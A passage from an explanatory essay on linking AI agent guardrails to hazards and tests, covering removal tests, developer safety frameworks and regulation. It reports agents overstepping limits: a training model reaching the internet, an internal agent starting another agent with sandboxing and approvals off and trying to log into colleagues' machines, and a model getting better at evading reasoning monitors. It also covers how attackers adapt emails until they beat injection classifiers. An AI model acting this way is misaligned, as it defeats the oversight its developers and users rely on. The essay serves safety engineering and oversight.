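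The calculation doesn't hold for an adaptive attacker. The 6 per cent is an average over emails like those in the test, but an attacker can keep changing an email until one version gets through and then send that version repeatedly. The classifier may miss that version close to 100 per cent of the time. More trials of the same kind don't solve this. The shop needs testers who see the classifier's verdicts and try to beat it, and it needs to limit how much a fooled agent can do. The account match helps because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

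Performance can also drop sharply without an adaptive attacker. BARBICAN, the gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested, caught 80.7 per cent of attacks on its own benchmark but only 31.2 per cent on an independent set. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.2 to 18 per cent. Most of the benchmark came from the developers' own prompt generator, which probably explains much of the drop. A publicly available classifier, used alone, caught 78.2 per cent of the attacks in the independent set, with slightly fewer false alarms than the whole gateway. Anyone relying on a trace link to the benchmark result would have greatly overestimated the gateway's performance.

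False alarms need their own test, and the harm they do depends on how rare attacks are. If 10 of 10,000 emails are malicious, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary emails will raise about 509 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. An employee who has to review every flagged email may soon start approving them without looking.

The test must also define a miss in the same terms as the hazard. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural guardrail on records of what agents did, and reports up to 16.5 percentage points more accuracy than the strongest earlier guardrail on a balanced test set. It labels a run safe if the agent reads a malicious instruction and declines to follow it, and unsafe if the agent attempts the harmful action, even when the tool call fails. This labelling suits H4, the hazard that the agent obeys hidden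 instructions. A test that only counts flagged emails would measure that hazard only indirectly.

### Removal tests

Another method is ablation, which means removing a control, rerunning the same tests and comparing the results to see what the control contributed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that everything else has to stay the same, which is difficult with agents. Deleting an instruction also shortens the prompt, and the shorter prompt may itself change how the model behaves.

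Removal tests could find dead controls, which no longer prevent anything. Unlike the search for orphans, these tests don't depend on anyone having recorded the right links. But their results can be dangerously wrong when two guardrails overlap.

Suppose the refund agent receives 100 requests for more than 500 dollars. The amount cap rejects all of them. Without the cap, the requests would go to an attentive employee, who would refuse every one.

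| Controls switched on | Excessive refunds paid, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Cap and human approval | 0 |
| Human approval only | 0 |
| Cap only | 0 |
| Neither | 100 |

Removing only the cap changes nothing, and neither does removing only human approval. An engineer who tested each removal separately could conclude that both guardrails were useless and delete both, and the agent would then pay all 100 refunds. The same thing would happen if she deleted one this year and the other next year, relying on the old test results.

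One solution is to average a control's effect over the different orders in which the controls could be added, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. The cap prevents 100 payments if it is added first and none if it is added after human approval, so its average contribution is 50, as is that of human approval. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with single removals when each agent in a team is duplicated, because removing one agent has no effect while its copy still does the work. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) measured the same masking inside small neural networks, where removing certain parts one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 per cent each time, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8 per cent.

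Testing all 64 (2⁶) combinations of the refund agent's six controls would cost about 5,100 dollars, at the roughly 80 dollars Hong and colleagues paid for one benchmark run. A trace matrix can cut this to eight runs, or about 640 dollars. Only H1 has two crosses, so the shop can run the full system once, once with each control removed on its own, and once with the cap and human approval both removed. This saving depends on the matrix's links being right. If human approval also catches refunds to the wrong account and nobody has recorded it, the shop will miss that overlap.

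### What "switched off" means

Many guardrails pass their doubtful cases to another guardrail, so the effect of removing the second one depends on what then happens to those cases. The BARBICAN gateway sends borderline prompts to a small neural classifier. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched this classifier off in three ways. When they let the borderline prompts continue as if allowed, 674 of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed. When they left those prompts unresolved, so that the gateway blocked nearly all of them, 135 decisions changed. When they used the gateway's emergency procedure, which treats the classifier's absence as a verdict of "malicious", 12 decisions changed.

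They then kept the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a fixed one. The gateway caught 12 more attacks than with the real classifier when the verdict was always "malicious", and missed 140 more when it was always "harmless". The classifier's verdict could therefore affect only 152 prompts, all of them attacks, so even a perfect classifier would do no better than one that always returned "malicious". This happened because the gateway had strict rules for releasing borderline prompts. When the researchers installed a much better classifier, it correctly classified 202 borderline prompts as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all of them.

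A matrix would link this classifier to a hazard, and the classifier could score well when tested alone. The classifier resembles the unconnected limit on Knight Capital's account. An easy way to find such cases is to replace a control's answers with a constant and check whether the system's behavior changes. In a simulated gateway with planted faults, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's version of this check detected a blocked release rule in all 42 settings. Comparing overall results before and after the fault detected it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy detected it in none.

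Their tests also revealed five handwritten rules, missing from the design documents, that sent suspicious prompts for review. Removing these rules reduced the share of attacks caught from 80.7 to 73.2 per cent. A trace matrix based on the documents would have omitted them, so the list of controls should come from the code. The size of the drop is less certain, since the programmers wrote the rules for patterns that their own prompt generator produces.

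BARBICAN is only one system, tested by the research group that built it, but the problem with the method of measurement seems to be more general. The researchers examined how 19 layered defences against prompt injection were evaluated, and 16 of the evaluations measured the contribution of parts by removing or isolating them. None of the 19 used constant answers, and only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a part that had been switched off.

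### Removing instructions and parts of the agent's software

Several studies from 2026 removed instructions from working agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 software projects, with and without the instruction files that the projects' developers had written. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while files written by a language model lowered it slightly. Both differences could be due to chance. The model-written files also increased the cost by more than 20 per cent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no benefit to correctness in three Python projects either, although its sample was too small to exclude gains of less than about 10 to 15 points.

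Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the agents mostly followed the instructions. The files changed what the agents did, for example by making them run more tests, but didn't help them solve more tasks. Some lines in such a file may still be useful for other reasons. A benchmark that only checks whether the bug is gone can't measure the value of a line such as "never delete the customer database", which isn't there to help the agent fix bugs.

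In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing a layer that approves the agent's code before it runs did not change the task completion rate, but the agent broke the policy more often. A test that measured only completed tasks would have missed the layer's effect. *AIR* (2026) measured recovery from incidents. An agent acting in a physical environment recovered in 92 per cent of cases with written rules for repairing the damage, and in 81 per cent without them.

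*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes removing each control and testing the system on the relevant danger: unauthorised requests without permission filtering, malformed requests without validation, and sensitive actions without confirmation. The full experiment has not yet been run, but the design is sensible. A trace matrix already contains the information it needs, because it links each control to the hazards to test after removing it.

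Wang and colleagues tested their science agent without its written advice, its action checks or its memory of what it had already observed, and also without all three. The full agent's average score was about 85, and removing any one part lowered it by 14 to 20 points. Removing all three lowered it by 47.5 points, close to the 49.3-point sum of the separate losses. The parts evidently did different jobs, so removing them one at a time gave a fair estimate of what each contributed.

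In the household simulation, the same researchers used a four-way comparison to test new action checks and a new set of written advice. The checks raised completed tasks from 21 to 31 out of 32. With the advice added as well, the total was 31 in one run and 30 in another, so the researchers kept the checks and dropped the advice. An engineer would want this sort of evidence before adding a guardrail, while no one yet has a stake in keeping it.

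A removal test that is too small or too narrow can also miss a real effect. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader removal tests during a later investigation showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company says the instruction reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

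Small effects take many runs to detect. A developer would need roughly 3,700 independent runs with the instruction, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 70 to 67 per cent. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction can reduce this number considerably, but 50 tasks will rarely be enough.

### Whether to delete an orphaned control

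The refund agent's banned-word list, C6, has no recorded hazard. If the shop removes it in a test and nothing bad happens, the shop still has a reasonable case for keeping it.

The argument for deleting it is that controls have drawbacks even when nobody notices them. Each check adds delay, and neural checks also use computing power. Rules in a prompt compete for the model's attention, and Hong and colleagues suggest that removing those that a program already enforces may help the model follow the rest. A wrong rule can also block useful actions for years, as the check on picking up lamps would have done if nobody had investigated. Engineers who keep every unexplained control will eventually end up with the safety clutter that Rae and colleagues describe.

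The guardrail may be worth keeping even though removing it had no visible effect in the test, because the hazard list may be incomplete. An engineer who has since left might have added the guardrail after an incident she never recorded. The test covered only situations that somebody thought of, and those are likely to be the ones already on the hazard list. The Therac-20's interlocks, for example, would have looked unnecessary to anyone who did not know about the software fault they protected against. Another control may also have hidden the effect of removing the guardrail.

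The weight each side deserves depends mostly on the possible loss. Suppose the word list costs the shop 30 dollars a month in staff time because it blocks harmless replies. If the worst it could prevent is an insulting email that costs 3,000 dollars in refunds and apologies, the list pays for itself only if it prevents more than one such email every 100 months. The shop can reasonably delete it and see what happens. But if an orphaned control with the same monthly cost might prevent a loss of 3 million dollars, it is worth keeping even if it prevents only one such loss every 100,000 months. No affordable test can show that a danger is rarer than that, so the decision has to rest on understanding what the control can stop.

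Before deleting the word list, the shop can ask its author about it, search the code's history, and look at what the list has blocked. It can then run the list in record-only mode, as Hong and colleagues did with their guardrails, logging the replies it would have blocked but letting them through. After a month, an employee can read those replies. If they are all harmless, the shop can delete the list and record when and why it did so. If any are harmful, the shop has found the missing hazard.

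Record-only mode is unsuitable for a control that might be preventing an irreversible action, such as a large payment or the deletion of a database. The engineer should instead test that control in a copy of the system with fake money and fake data, removing it and its suspected backup controls at the same time.

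## What AI developers and regulators document

Customers, insurers and regulators can only read what the developer publishes, whereas an engineer at the refund shop can ask a colleague why a control exists or run the agent without it. A published document would be as useful to these outsiders as a trace matrix only if it named the hazards, linked each control to a hazard and each test to a control, and explained what happens when one of these changes. Developers come closest to this for catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon. They publish much less about everyday failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

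### Capability thresholds

The largest developers organise their safety policies around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Twelve companies promise safeguards for released models in their policies, so at least three do so without a capability threshold that would require them.

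Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first applied the Critical rule to cybersecurity in September 2026. It concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

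These rules link dangers to safeguards, but it is less clear how developers choose the dangers. Mylius found in 2025 that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method of finding hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document on how the company meets its legal duties, refers to "structured processes" without describing them. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory.

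OpenAI's governance framework is more specific about change. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, it updates its report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities, if new uses increase the risk, or after a serious incident. At least every six months, it also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The examples all concern the model and its use. They don't include an engineer weakening a classifier, although the general rule would cover that if it materially undermined the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

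### A biological threat, from scenario to test

Public documents on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, let readers trace one threat most of the way from hazard to guardrail.

| Step | What OpenAI or its outside testers have published |
|---|---|
| Loss | More than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident |
| Threat | A person with only basic technical training makes a known biological weapon with the model's help |
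| Capability | The model meets the High threshold for biology and chemistry |
| Requirement | "High-standard safeguards against misuse before deployment" |
| Controls | Refusals trained into the model, and classifiers around it |
| Test | Requests for help with evading screening, with and without the classifiers |
| Result | Weak refusals in an early variant, which OpenAI then fixed |

The loss and the threat come from the governance framework, and the requirement comes from OpenAI's table of thresholds and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the capability rating from the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the test.

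SecureBio, an outside tester, received the model three weeks before its release and tested it with different safeguards switched on. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused to help evade screening (presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders), and it refused less often than earlier OpenAI models had with theirs off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

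With all production safeguards on, every variant refused from the start, so a test of the complete system would have missed the problem. The classifiers hid the missing refusals, much as human approval would hide a missing cap on refunds. A matrix would have listed two controls against this threat, although only one had much effect on these requests.

The public record doesn't state a testable requirement for the safeguards. A tester can't check whether safeguards are "high-standard", and the governance framework says only that OpenAI reduces risks to acceptable levels. An outsider therefore can't tell what refusal rate would have delayed the release. OpenAI also describes the model's safeguards as its strongest yet, but that doesn't show they are strong enough.

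OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which cover how the company designs safeguards and verifies that they work. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews these reports before recommending whether to release a model. Even a complete report could not show how many attacks a model's refusals prevent, because such attacks are too rare to count.

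Other developers use similar controls against this kind of threat. GovAI's August 2026 report *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* compares five practices across developers: filtering training data, training the finished model further, monitoring, restricting access, and evaluating before release.

### Safeguards before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, describes which safeguards the company relies on at each stage of a model's life. The fullest account of it is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm alone. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the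 company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users across several accounts. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

Some of these controls have a test or a checkable requirement. OpenAI tests the isolation of the research environment by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. A central system must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and output also stops if the central system fails.

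However, the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. When a model in training reached the internet in September, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If staff spent most of that time deciding whether to stop it, carrying out the order faster would have saved little. The rules OpenAI announced in August give staff 30 minutes to decide.

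OpenAI relies on monitoring at all three stages, so much of its argument depends on how well monitoring works. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests. Mowshowitz sees no plan to fix this and expects such monitoring to be of little value where it matters most. The governance framework has a tier for models that can reliably evade this kind of monitoring, but that tier is exploratory. Outsiders can see that the control has weakened, but not how weak it would have to become before OpenAI held a model back.

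OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation's rigour hard to match. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

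日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. This gives the documentation some of the power that aviation certifiers have to block a release. But OpenAI sets the standard, and the committees overseeing these decisions belong to the company and the foundation behind it.

### Deleted files and leaked data

The refund agent would have to issue two million wrongful refunds of 500 dollars each to cause a billion dollars of damage. The documents that best link guardrails to hazards don't cover ordinary agent failures, which are far too small, so readers have to look for those failures in system cards.

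OpenAI's system card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, contains something close to a trace matrix. A table pairs each risk with a mitigation, and later sections give the evaluation and results for each risk. The evaluations are designed around risks, so a good result doesn't necessarily show which mitigation produced it.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and run code, mentions additional safeguards for new risks such as terminal access. Terminal access creates at least two hazards, because the agent could delete a user's files or send them to a stranger. OpenAI limited the terminal's network access, which makes it harder for the agent to send files out but doesn't prevent it from deleting them.

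Newer cards also report tests of how a model responds to restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate evaluations for prompt injection, respecting warnings and respecting Auto-Review, a check that can send a coding agent's risky actions back to the user. When OpenAI updated two other models in October, it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with the same three headings. Repeating the tests should show whether the update made any of the links between guardrails and hazards out of date.

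OpenAI also tested a new monitoring system for its internal agents by replaying a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model started a second coding agent with approvals and sandboxing switched off, although it didn't need to. In another, it looked for a missing resource by logging in to other machines, and tried and failed to access some that belonged to other employees.

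Whether that last case is minor depends on the hazard. The model did no damage, but if the hazard is "the agent uses access that nobody gave it", the monitor missed a clear example, and only the other machines' protection stopped the model. The replay is also a fairly easy test because the designers had already seen these failures, so it can't show how well the monitor would catch a new one.

### What surveys of deployed agents found

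OpenAI's cards are more detailed than what most agent developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents and found that most developers share little about safety. Seven of the authors used only public information to fill in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. A second person checked every entry, and the reviewers had to resolve disagreements on only 37.

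Half of the developers publish a general safety framework, according to the AI Agent Index website. The press summary *Study* (2026) reports that only four of the 30 agents have their own safety documents, and that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents have any disclosed evaluation of the agent rather than the model. Developers of browser agents, which give users little opportunity to intervene during a task, left 64 per cent of the safety fields unreported.

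Digital Commerce 360 (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI among the few agents with their own safety documents. Buyers of most other agents have to rely on general claims about the underlying model. The refund shop can't learn from such claims whether a permission check around the model works.

An outsider can't tell from an empty field whether a company has no record or keeps its record private. A company may withhold a full trace matrix to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Only one of the five Chinese agents in the index has a documented safety framework, but according to the website, this may reflect documentation practices rather than an absence of safeguards. Even a successful company may have no links at all, though, like the telecommunications firm that Fucci and colleagues studied.

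*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what 12 public agent systems record while they run, and also relied on public documentation.

| What the system records or requires | Systems that fully document it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Tool outputs | 11 |
| File changes | 9 |
| Structured logs | 7 |
| Test runs | 5 |
| Screenshots | 4 |
| Evidence before a task counts as finished | 2 |

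Ng and colleagues are most concerned about the last row. They want the software around a model to reject the model's claim that it has finished a task unless a program can verify the evidence without trusting the model. A repeated test run or a lookup of a cited court case would count as evidence, but the model's own explanation would not. Only the documentation for GitHub's Copilot coding agent and OSWorld describes such a gate. OSWorld is a benchmark, so only one of the 11 deployed products has a documented gate. Copilot's gate depends largely on the tests each software project supplies.

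Comparing the bank account with the orders could serve as such a gate for the refund agent, but it would reveal a duplicate refund only after the money had left the account. Ng and colleagues therefore also want controls that act before the agent does.

The audit shows that most of these systems keep enough data to reconstruct what an agent did. It did not cover whether anyone had recorded why a control was there, so it does not show how often controls are linked to hazards.

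Ng and colleagues also reviewed 52 public incidents and judged that a working control, such as a permission check or a sandbox, would have fully prevented 40 of them. In effect, they drew the missing links between hazards and controls, already knowing what had gone wrong. They say that defining the evidence required for each kind of task is a one-time engineering job. That seems optimistic, since agents' tools and tasks change, and ordinary software teams already struggle to keep their traceability links current.

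### What official texts require

Few AI agents are subject to rules like those for aircraft or medical software. The documents that come closest to such rules differ in whom they bind and in how fully they cover the links between guardrails, hazards and threat models.

| Text | Does it bind? | Link from hazard to control | Link from control to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, in substance | Tests of the system, not of each control |
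| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, but it is a recognised way to meet binding duties | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, developers assess their safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if a contract or customer demands it | A reason for each control | Not for each control |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | Developers should manage the risks they find | A general check that controls work |
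| UK guidance on misuse safeguards | No | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's risk-management duty applies to uses that the EU classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The EU has been postponing the dates when this duty takes effect. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, adopt measures targeted at them, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and keep this process up to date. A provider could meet these requirements without recording which test would show that a particular guardrail had failed. The online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

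The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Following the code of practice is one way to show compliance, much as following DO-178C is for aircraft software. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show compliance another way. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code, so the framework's threat models, safeguard tests and update rules are a fair guide to the code's requirements. OpenAI also uses the framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which is binding and covers catastrophic risks. These duties fall on the model's developer and normally not on a shop that builds an agent with the model.

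ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a statement of applicability, which lists the organisation's controls with a reason for including or excluding each one. This resembles a backward trace, and if it were applied to individual guardrails, someone would have to explain the banned-word list. But most of the standard's controls are policies and processes. Koch, working from public descriptions of the ISO and NIST frameworks, concludes that an organisation could satisfy one of them and still have an agent without meaningful runtime controls.

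In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a draft on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. A standard for authorisation would make permission checks easier to build and compare, but each developer would still have to work out which hazards those checks address in its own product.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) guidance on misuse safeguards covers the most of the chain. Under it, developers state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, and plan how to reassess them after release. Because the guidance deals with misuse, it is less helpful for accidents, such as an agent deleting files by mistake. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announces further work on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but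 it does not seek to mandate requirements.

### Flexible duties or prescribed links

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the US already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would then check the safeguards. At present a few developers write their own rules, and the proposal argues that without common levels, regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports this argument, because SecureBio could report how often the model refused, but the published framework set no pass mark to compare that rate with.

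The main argument for flexibility is that threats change faster than rules. AISI observes that capabilities have advanced faster than several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear during development. A list of required safeguards written in 2025 could easily have focused on released models and missed one that escapes during training. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Legislatures usually take longer to revise rules. Prescribed links between guardrails and hazards can also become mere paperwork, as the audits of safety-critical software projects suggest.

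Both arguments are sound, but the case for flexibility applies mainly to rules that prescribe particular safeguards. A law could instead require developers to record a threat and a test for every safeguard, and let them choose all three. IEC 62304 works roughly this way for medical software. It requires manufacturers to trace hazards to controls and tests, but lets them choose the controls. A new threat would not make such a rule outdated, because developers would add it to their records. The rule would not guarantee good safeguards, and developers could fill in the records carelessly, so someone outside the company would have to check at least some of the entries.
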